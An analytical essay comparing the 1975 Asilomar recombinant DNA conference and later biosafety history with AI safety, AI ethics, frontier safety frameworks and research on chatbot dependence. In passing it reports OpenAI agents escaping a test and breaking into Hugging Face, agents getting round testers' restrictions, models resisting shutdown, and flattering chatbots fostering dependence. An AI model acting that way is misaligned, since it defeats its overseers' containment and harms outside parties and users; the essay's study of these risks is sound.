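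Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, dates the debate about altering human beings to about 1960. The geneticist Hermann Muller was then telling audiences that cloning could give the world more people like Einstein and Lincoln. At a London symposium in 1962, Francis Crick, who co-discovered DNA's structure, proposed a tax on children to encourage "more socially desirable" people to have them. Marc Klein, a French scientist who had survived Auschwitz, pointed out that such policies would reinforce inequality. According to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, nobody answered him. Brandt argues that the Asilomar meeting narrowed this moral debate to laboratory risks and their regulation.

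The immediate cause of the meeting was an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. He wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object. That summer Berg described the plan at a school for biologists in Sicily, where about eighty people argued about it until midnight. According to a 1978 history quoted by Cobb, the audience talked mainly about ethics, but Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards. Berg put off the experiment. In *Nature* in 2008, he wrote that he did so because of the health hazard, as several scientists had feared that the bacteria might escape and cause cancer.

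In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. Researchers complied, and one company that sold the necessary enzymes enclosed a notice telling customers not to use them for the postponed work. Berg's group also called for an international meeting to decide how the research could safely resume.

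### Who came to Asilomar and what they discussed

*Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) counts 153 participants at the conference: 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg drew up the final list. The organisers wanted senior scientists, not representatives of organisations, which kept out Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. They had invited its member Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, but he could not come, and they turned down the younger colleague he suggested. The group sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the research alone. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

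Nobody had measured the hazards, and the experiments that could measure them were the ones in dispute. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match. People who disagreed about recombinant DNA in general could then agree about particular cases. Their final statement had four levels:

| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
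|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that produces fine sprays |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from primates into bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure to keep air from flowing out, weakened bacteria |
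| High | Some work with highly dangerous microbes | Airlocks, showers, filtered or burnt exhaust air, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, proposed that researchers breed weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. Participants also agreed that nobody should yet do certain experiments, even in the most secure laboratories available.

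David Baltimore, one of the organisers, excluded biological weapons from the discussion in his opening remarks. He called the issue very serious and said recombinant DNA was possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare", but that the meeting was not designed to deal with it. One of the meeting's working groups, which had just written that military use might be the greatest hazard of all, disagreed and wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against such use. The organisers left this out. When asked why, Baltimore said participants were split over whether the matter was practical or "philosophical", and that some saw it as a question of free inquiry.

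South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) gives another reason: the organisers said the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered the subject. Cobb's evidence makes this doubtful, at least for Baltimore. Shortly after the meeting, Baltimore told the other organisers that he had publicly suggested a treaty, and that an official from the American arms control agency had then phoned him to say the convention already prohibited new weapons of this kind.

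The convention came into force a month after the meeting, but it did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA. A debate in California probably would not have stopped that programme, although Fredrickson's list of participants includes five Soviet scientists. The omission more likely left the participants with a poorer understanding of the danger. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, was not there, and Cobb thinks Meselson's knowledge would have improved the discussion.

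The best defence of the narrow agenda is that the participants had only three and a half days, and the meeting would probably have ended without any rules if they had also had to agree on the future of human heredity. Baltimore told them that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. On the third evening, the lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident and how the Department of Labor might regulate their laboratories. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, recalled in an interview with Michigan Public (2025) that they had warned the scientists that others would step in if they did not act. The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and when the participants voted shortly before lunch the next day, only four or five opposed it.

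The agenda also served the scientists' interests. They accepted limits on their experiments partly so that they, rather than Congress, would write the rules. This is the protection of autonomy that Gieryn described, although it required the scientists to postpone research and pay for expensive laboratories.

### Rules tied to research money

The day after the meeting, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules. The committee then drafted formal guidelines. Many scientists thought the draft too lax, and the committee tightened it after 48 biologists signed a protest. NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. It had no power to make law, so they bound only its own laboratories and the institutions that took its money. Peterson points out that NIH also had a conflict of interest,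 because it was paying for the research it had to restrain.

Fredrickson, by then director of NIH, brought in some of the people whom the organisers of Asilomar had left out. He consulted a second committee that included two ethicists, two students and a judge, and by 1979 non-scientists were to make up a third of the main committee. The guidelines also required each funded institution to have its own biosafety committee, which under present policy must include at least two outsiders. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings before a board made up mostly of ordinary citizens, then added its own requirements to NIH's. By this time, scientists had largely decided which questions were up for debate. The outsiders could ask for stricter conditions, but the process they had joined was for managing the research and did not consider whether anyone should do it.

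Experiments resumed in 1976, and Peterson reports that no recombinant material escaped. After further workshops concluded that the worst fears would not come true, NIH relaxed the rules. The technique later produced human insulin and new vaccines. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call this a remarkable success but say the original fears were greatly overstated. The lack of accidents is weak evidence that the precautions worked, because harmless experiments would have had the same result. Some precautions were wasted. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, describe a high-security laboratory in Heidelberg that became obsolete soon after it was built because the rules had changed.

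In *Remembering the Future* (2015), J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar of science and democracy, criticised the usual account of these events, in which scientists see a new technology coming, identify its risks and propose limits, while lawmakers and the public lag behind. Hurlbut objects that this account makes scientists the judges of which questions deserve public debate. The history of the NIH committees partly supports him, but scientists could not keep the other questions out of public debate for long. Brandt finds that people in West Germany kept discussing gene technology together with cloning, embryo research and the memory of Nazi eugenics. Molecular biologists complained that the public was confusing science with science fiction, although scientists had supplied much of that fiction in the 1960s.

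### How the excluded questions came back

Biological weapons became a major concern of American science policy in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists and killed five people. The FBI eventually named a researcher at an army biodefence laboratory as the suspect. Congress restricted access to dangerous microbes in 2002, and in 2004 the government set up an advisory board on biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate misuse.

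The board's most controversial case was hard to classify as either biosecurity or biosafety. In 2011 two research teams reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals through the air. This was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a microbe a new ability. The board first recommended unanimously that journals withhold the details, mainly because terrorists might use them. In March 2012, after reading fuller versions of the papers, it recommended publishing both. Critics then asked whether the benefits of such research were worth the risks.

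Accidents soon seemed as worrying as terrorism. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a government storeroom, and material from an Ebola experiment went to a laboratory with weaker precautions than the material required. The government paused new funding for some gain-of-function experiments that year and resumed it in 2017. It announced wider reviews in 2024, after a long dispute over whether the virus that causes COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The bird flu experiments raised all three questions that biologists had separated: whether the virus might escape, whether someone might misuse it, and whether anyone should make it.

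Gene editing brought back the oldest of the excluded questions. *Trust in Science* compares the 1974 letter with later calls for a ban on human germline editing, which makes genetic changes that a person's descendants inherit. Berg and Baltimore were themselves among the scientists who urged restraint in 2015. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. The Asilomar precautions were meant to keep altered organisms inside the laboratory, so they offer little help when the purpose of the editing is to produce a child.

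### Evans on bioethics and government commissions

While biologists were writing safety rules, a new profession was taking over the ethical questions. In *Playing God?* (2002), the sociologist John Evans tried to explain why the debate about human genetic engineering had, in his view, become shallower. According to Wolpe's (2003) review of the book, Evans's main evidence was patterns of citation in the literature from 1959 to 1974, which he used to trace the alliances and claims of scientists and theologians.

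Evans borrowed Max Weber's distinction between arguing about ends and arguing about means. Whether people should try to improve the human species is a question about ends, while whether a treatment is safe and the patient has consented is a question about means, because it assumes that treatment is worth pursuing. In the 1960s scientists and theologians argued about ends. The theologians alarmed the public, and legislators began to consider restrictions. According to Evans, scientists responded by claiming only to relieve suffering, and by steering the debate away from legislation and into government advisory commissions. These commissions had little power and tended to discuss means. Bioethicists served on them, also argued about means, and so gained jurisdiction over questions that theologians had claimed.

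The scientists at Asilomar dealt mostly with laboratory safety and said little about the ethics of engineering human beings. *Splicing Life*, a commission's 1982 report, dealt mostly with those ethical questions and said little about laboratory safety, which suggests that the separation ran in both directions.

Wolpe, a bioethicist, admired Evans's book but objected that older codes of research ethics already used much of the language Evans attributes to the commissions, and that the commissions also wrote about human dignity and the purposes of science. He added that bioethicists constantly argue about ultimate ends in journals and the press. Wolpe also thinks commissions in a liberal democracy may be right to leave such arguments to churches, newspapers and private conversation.

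His most damaging objection is that Evans does not count people as bioethicists if they argue about ends, which excludes several founders of the field and Leon Kass, who chaired President Bush's bioethics council. Under that definition, bioethicists are bound to look narrow. Evans's claim that bioethicists made the debate shallower depends on the definition, unlike his account of how scientists avoided legislation. The field labels in *Mind the Gap!* are circular in a similar way.

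### Why safety decisions are also ethical ones

Biosafety specialists still do much of their work without ethicists. In *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, Resnik (2024), a bioethicist at an NIH institute, notes that the US government invited no ethicists to a major biosafety meeting in 2020, and that bioethicists themselves have preferred to write about bioterrorism. Resnik argues that biosafety decisions require moral judgement even when they look purely technical.

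He divides risk assessment into three steps: listing the possible harms and benefits, estimating how likely each one is, and deciding whether the benefits justify the harms. The third step is a moral decision, and values can also affect the second when there is little evidence. Experts' estimates of the risk from the bird flu research differed by several orders of magnitude. If an escape would kill a million people, an expert who puts the annual chance at one in 10,000 expects an average of 100 deaths a year, while one who puts it at one in ten million expects 0.1. Better data could reduce that disagreement, but deciding how many expected deaths a possible vaccine is worth would still be a moral judgment.

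The choice of laboratory is also partly a moral one, because working at a lower biosafety level saves the laboratory money but can leave other people with more of the risk. Modern laboratories work at one of four levels, and each step up costs more and makes the work harder. Resnik reports that an American team altered a coronavirus in a level 3 laboratory, while a researcher in Wuhan did similar experiments at level 2.

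Those other people have usually not agreed to the danger. A laboratory worker can learn about it and refuse the job, but someone who lives nearby cannot. Resnik looks to democratic decisions to make up for this missing consent, but his examples show that local opposition does not always succeed. In Kansas, the government built a high-security laboratory for animal diseases even though many residents opposed it. In Florida, a company wanted to release genetically modified mosquitoes near the community of Key Haven, but it held its trial elsewhere after residents voted against the release.

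Resnik's argument is sound, but it does not show that bioethicists should make these decisions. If weighing a risk is a moral matter, an ethicist has no more right than a virologist to impose an answer on Key Haven. An ethicist can point out that a technical recommendation contains a moral choice and help the people affected discuss it.

### The 2025 anniversary meeting

Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for a meeting called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. The organisers of the 1975 meeting had all been biologists, but this time the organisers included Luis Campos, a historian of science. They made pathogen research and biological weapons one of the main themes, reversing Baltimore's decision. Other themes were synthetic cells, the use of AI in biology, and organisms intended for release into the environment, for which containment is not a solution.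 Campos told Michigan Public that he kept hearing echoes of the 1975 discussions, although the technologies had changed.

The wider agenda corrected the most obvious omissions but made it harder to write a single set of rules, and no public funder adopted the results the next day. Money had also changed the field. The South Seattle Emerald doubts that anyone could repeat the original meeting now that nearly everyone involved has a financial stake in the results. It says the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let universities own inventions from publicly funded research, set off a rush of investment that made scientists more secretive.

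### Where the comparison with AI holds

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute followed the biologists' precedent, and borrowed its name, when it brought AI researchers to the same conference centre, where they endorsed 23 "Asilomar AI Principles". The principles covered more than the narrow agenda of 1975, including privacy, shared prosperity, an arms race in autonomous weapons and systems that improve themselves, though none mentioned discrimination by name. Under one principle, efforts to reduce a risk should be in proportion to its expected impact, which is close to the rule that Berg thought had saved the 1975 meeting. Unlike the AI principles, the biologists' rules specified which experiments needed gloves and which needed an airlock, and a funder made following them a condition of its grants.

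The 1974 request to postpone experiments also succeeded, while the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training failed. Berg and several other signatories of the 1974 request were leaders in the research they asked people to postpone. The signatories named two kinds of experiment and promised a meeting within months. Their field was small and had few products to sell. Peterson reports that some commentators think the Asilomar approach can work only under such conditions, and the companies training large AI models in 2023 met none of them.

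The two subjects are most alike when it comes to accidents. Researchers in biosafety and in the older kind of AI safety both try to prevent harm that nobody intends, and both can test a dangerous thing in a closed space. The escape of the OpenAI agents that left their test and broke into Hugging Face resembles a laboratory leak. But leaks are the central problem of biosafety, whereas AI systems mostly do harm after a company has deliberately released them. If a medical program misses tumours in one group of patients, better containment would not help them. Developers also have no good equivalent of Brenner's weakened bacteria, because a stolen copy of a model will run on any suitable computer.

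Misuse corresponds fairly well to biosecurity, and the subject had a similar history in both fields. The organisers of Asilomar set weapons aside in 1975, much as Amodei and colleagues set aside deliberate attacks in 2016. Specialists in both fields later found that they could not keep accidents and deliberate misuse apart. Biologists now often manage biosafety and biosecurity in one programme, as Beeckman and Rüdelsheim describe in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* (2020). The dispute over the bird flu papers also resembles the one over whether AI researchers should publish methods that criminals could use. The comparison works less well when an AI agent gets around its testers' restrictions, because a virus can evolve but does not search for ways to escape.

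AI ethics has a different history from bioethics. Evans describes bioethics as a profession that gained its authority through government commissions, and he accuses it of serving scientists' goals. AI ethics grew largely through criticism of companies, in studies such as *Gender Shades*. It also moved partly in the opposite direction to the one Evans describes. Researchers at the 2014 fairness workshop asked how to remove bias from a classifier while keeping it accurate, which is a question about means. Many in the field later asked who should hold power over such systems and whether companies should build them at all. Evans's theory therefore cannot explain how AI safety and AI ethics separated. It may be more useful as a warning, if governments start appointing ethicists to official bodies whose remit already assumes that development will continue.

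The largest difference is in enforcement. NIH could require containment because universities needed its grants, but companies pay for most research on the most advanced AI. In 2023 Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. A company can change levels it sets for itself, and no public funder is in a position to enforce them by withdrawing money.

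Biologists did find ways to extend the rules to private companies. American officials arranged for the Food and Drug Administration to approve recombinant products only if their makers had followed the NIH guidelines. Britain gave its regulator legal authority over industrial, university and government laboratories. A government that wanted similar rules for AI could require companies to follow them before selling a system, or write them into law, without funding any of the research.

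The biological history suggests only that a narrow agenda helped scientists agree on usable rules quickly, and that it did little damage where another body was already dealing with what they left out. Biological weapons were covered by a treaty, though a weak one. Nothing comparable covered the question of whether to do a risky experiment at all, which was still causing disputes almost fifty years later. The same test, whether another body is already dealing with the omitted issue, applies to the British government's decision to drop bias from its AI institute's remit.

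Resnik's point about consent applies to AI with little change. People who live near a laboratory bear a risk that its staff chose to take, which is why American biosafety committees must include outsiders. Similarly, OpenAI's staff chose to run the test that their agents escaped from, but Hugging Face had no say in how secure it was.

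## What the separation did to research priorities

When one field neglects a problem, the damage depends on whether another field studies it. In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro asked what happened to research on harm to Black people as AI safety grew. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven cover machine learning, AI in general or language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a smaller meeting on equity and access in algorithms.

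A language model assigned each paper to one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or everything else. A second pass with longer instructions dropped papers in which ethics or safety was only a minor topic, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. It also recorded the methods and harms mentioned in their abstracts.

Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of everything the conferences accepted. Ethics grew more slowly, from 318 papers (4.6%) to 1,213 (6.0%). Safety therefore overtook ethics, but published research on ethics did not shrink. The two fields' abstracts differ a great deal:

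| What the abstract reports | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Any harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race, six of them merely as an attribute of a dataset. None named Black communities.

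Silva and Oduro interpret these results through the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as representing all of humanity. In their view, AI safety does the same by treating harm that would reach that man as catastrophe and harm to Black people, however severe, as bias. They stated in advance what evidence would count against this view, such as research on race growing alongside safety research at the mainstream conferences, and found none.

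### How much follows from the definitions

Silva and Oduro defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Each paper could have only one label, and the instructions classified work on social bias in language models as ethics unless its authors treated it mainly as a safety problem. Most papers on racial bias in chatbots would therefore have been excluded from the safety category before anyone counted how many safety papers mention race.

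The definitions also widen the gap between 11% and 78%. Ethics papers were defined by their concern with harm to people, so most were bound to mention it. Catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people or social groups, so an abstract about keeping a model from helping to make a biological weapon could count as mentioning no such harm.

Some of safety's growth has a similar cause. Silva and Oduro classed attacks on image classifiers as reliability, but attacks on large language models as safety. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would have moved from reliability to safety while doing much the same kind of work. Their labels matched 81% of the ethics labels in *Mind the Gap!*, which uses a broader definition, but only 27% of its safety labels.

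They chose the narrow definition because companies act on it, and they acknowledge that it produces part of the result. To get around this, they rely on three measures that they consider independent of the labels. One is how rarely safety papers mention race, which is not really independent, for the reason already given. Another is the vocabulary of the 254 papers that focus on race, only three of which describe racial harm in safety terms. This is evidence about word choice, but "discrimination" is the ordinary word for the harm, and a safety researcher might use it too.

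Their best measure is where the research on race appeared. The three ethics conferences published 55% of the 254 papers on race, but only 2.5% of all the papers. The four conferences on machine learning and general AI, where most safety papers appeared, published 30 of the 254. These figures may miss some work, because nobody coded race in the reliability or general classes, but the definition of safety alone cannot explain such a large imbalance.

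The most troubling examples concern methods that safety researchers themselves use. Papers from 2020 to 2025 found that toxicity classifiers, alignment training and methods for removing toxic speech harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro found that all these papers presented the harm as an ethics problem. But several appeared at AAAI or language-processing conferences, where safety researchers also publish, so separate venues do not explain why a developer might overlook them. Researchers could check whether developers have overlooked them by counting how many later papers on toxicity filters cite the early ones or report results by dialect.

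### Which risks make companies act

Definitions have more direct consequences in frontier safety frameworks, which set out how companies will manage severe risks from their most advanced models. A typical framework describes a dangerous ability, the tests for it, and the safeguards a model needs once it has that ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the idea to 2023 and lists twelve companies' frameworks.

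Crossing a threshold in one of these documents can require substantial resources. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to strengthen its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

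Few frameworks contain anything comparable for discrimination. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and the combined risks of misalignment and AI that does AI research. OpenAI (2026) listed similar subjects in a framework it published to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only a minority of frameworks add risks such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation.

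Companies seldom explain such omissions, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk. The risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Criteria like these can leave out a serious harm because it is old and gradual. A hiring program that unfairly rejects Black applicants is a plausible and measurable risk, but employers discriminated long before AI, the harm builds up over many decisions, and a court can remedy some of it.

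Google DeepMind states that Google's other responsibility practices deal with risks outside the framework. But a reader of the framework cannot tell how biased a model would have to be before Google delayed its release.

Silva and Oduro name two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere, but they overstate NVIDIA's rule when they write that discrimination at scale leads to mandatory review by its ethics committee. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) does list at-scale discrimination among four hazards of frontier models, but committee approval depends on a model's risk class, from 1 to 5, which is based on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. A narrow text-generating model that a bank used to summarise loan applications would probably be in class 2, where engineers only have to document their test results. NVIDIA also said it was not developing any frontier models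 at the time.

NVIDIA's formula for scoring hazards gives gradual harm a lower score as well:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for worse hazards. A frequent, permanent, hidden fault that strikes suddenly and at random scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64, the maximum. A fault that is just as frequent, permanent and hidden, but builds up gradually and is confined to one group of people, would score 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 0.5) = 25 if NVIDIA's engineers treated it as "localized". The formula has no term for how many people are hurt or how badly.

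Cohere is a better exception. It sells models to businesses, and the scope of its framework (Cohere, 2025) follows their concerns, covering ordinary use as well as malicious use. In one example, a program that summarises job applicants' CVs, Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity of a discriminatory outcome as high, since someone may lose the chance of a job. It also recognises that a model does harm if it refuses to summarise CVs in other languages more often than those in English. Cohere calls these ratings illustrative, so they are not thresholds for stopping a release. The same framework rejects radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of AI acting autonomously, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

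Even when a company lists a risk, it may do little about it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the largest companies had published fuller frameworks, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

Silva and Oduro think the frameworks also influence research by determining which tests get built, which in turn affects what researchers can fund and publish. Their data offer little support for this. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers they collected dealt mainly with biological risk, dangerous-capability tests, scheming, or ways to control an untrustworthy model. However, much of the work on these topics appears in company reports and preprints, which they did not collect. A researcher could test the claim by comparing the number of papers on manipulation before and after companies added it to their frameworks.

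### Why so few researchers study people

Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Manipulation happens in people's minds, so a test of a model's output alone can miss it. A company representative told Axios that the new evaluations included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Studies with human participants are rare in both fields, though the ten conferences Silva and Oduro examined did not include the main one on how people use computers.

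In work published in August 2026, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, whom they found mainly through IASEAI's conference, and interviewed 17. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers all valued studies with people more than they carried them out. Respondents rated how much various barriers to such studies had affected them, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8, with no significant differences between disciplines.

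Researchers described these barriers in interviews. One had fully planned a $300,000 experiment on how people interact with AI but could not run it after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Some said their supervisors had opposed studies with people. One doctoral student planned to slip social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research.

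Training made a difference too. Uncertainty about methods averaged 1.9 among technical researchers and 0.87 among sociotechnical ones. Technical researchers also had a weaker preference for human studies over methods such as automated benchmarks. Some of their doubts were reasonable, since interviewees from several disciplines criticised badly designed experiments, and companies may update a model before a study of it is finished.

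These answers suggest that merging the fields would not by itself produce many more studies of people, because everyone is short of time and money. Joint training might help with the uncertainty about methods. The sample probably understates resistance to such studies, since people who attend a conference on both safety and ethics are likely more open to them than colleagues who don't.

Research on explainable AI shows the risk of testing with people late. Developers assumed that people would work better with a system that explained its answers, but Bo and colleagues cite later experiments in which explanations led people to rely on the system too much and make worse decisions.

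### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening and after some months stops calling his friends. A safety researcher might suspect that training rewarded the model for pleasing him. An ethics researcher might ask whether the company profits from his attachment and what it owes him. The case doesn't fit the existing categories well. It is an accident only if the company did not want him to become attached, and nobody is attacking him. The manipulation threshold in Google DeepMind's framework concerns people who misuse a model, so it would not clearly cover him either.

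Researchers in AI ethics had a place for this kind of harm fairly early. Taxonomies that Weidinger and colleagues presented at FAccT in 2022, and Shelby and colleagues at AIES in 2023, covered harm that people experience while using AI. Bo and colleagues put emotional over-reliance in that category, and the large experiments on dependence that they cite came later:

- **Fang and colleagues, 2025:** A randomised study followed people over time to measure the psychological and social effects of extended chatbot use.
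- **Kirk and colleagues, 2025:** A study examined how the effects of relationships with AI vary with dose and exposure.
- **Cheng and colleagues, 2026:** A paper in *Science* reported that flattering AI made people more dependent and less inclined to act for the benefit of others.

Separation between the fields is only one possible cause of the apparent delay between the taxonomies and the experiments. ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022, and researchers then had to wait for people to use chatbots heavily for months before they could study such use. Randomised studies are also slow and expensive, as the survey respondents complained. If separation did slow the work, safety researchers with access to models and money should have been slower to take up dependence than other problems that became visible at the same time, but nobody has made that comparison.

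The three studies do not look like duplicates, since they dealt with different topics (extended use, dose and flattery). Kirk and colleagues also combined methods that the two fields usually keep apart. To study effects on people, they used steering vectors, an interpretability technique that strengthens or weakens a trait in a model by changing its internal activity. The separation did not prevent such work, though it may have made it rarer. Three prominent studies cannot show whether smaller teams repeated one another's experiments. Finding out would require listing the studies of dependence by date and method and checking whether later ones cite earlier work from the other field.

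### Costs and benefits

The evidence shows that published safety research seldom uses data from people or from systems in use, and that most company frameworks set no level of discrimination that would trigger action. The separation could plausibly have contributed to both gaps, but a shortage of time and money also explains the first, and companies had commercial and legal reasons for the second. The separation could also plausibly have delayed research on dependence or led developers to ignore the racial effects of their filters, but neither effect has been shown.

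Separation also had benefits, though the evidence for them is similarly limited. Specialists can study one subject in depth. Silva and Oduro counted 761 safety papers on interpretability, most of which did not need interviews or audits. They also counted 70 ethics papers on how people can contest a decision or obtain redress, a subject that depends more on law and procedure than on a model's internal workings. Automated metrics work well for testing whether an attack on a model succeeds, but poorly for drawing conclusions about the people who use the model.

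Separate conferences seem to have protected work that other venues seldom publish. At NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine learning conference, almost half of the ethics papers concern privacy, which involves a lot of mathematics. FAccT and AIES publish much more on governance, participation and accountability. FAccT alone published 79 of the papers focused on race, more than twice as many as the four machine learning and general AI conferences together. Without FAccT, researchers might have sent more of these papers to machine learning conferences, but reviewers there might have rejected them.

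Unfashionable theory also survived within AI safety. Agent foundations fell to a tiny share of safety papers because the rest of the field grew. Based on the percentages, there were about six agent foundations papers in 2020 and seven or eight in 2025.

An independent field can also change what a company regards as a risk. Cohere rated discriminatory hiring as highly likely because there was already "a large body of research" on it, and researchers could publish that work without showing that discrimination could lead to a catastrophe. Silva and Oduro want safety researchers to confront racism, but they also warn against using their results to absorb research on race into AI safety on that field's existing terms. If that happened, the people who decide what counts as a safety problem would also decide which criticism of their field to publish.
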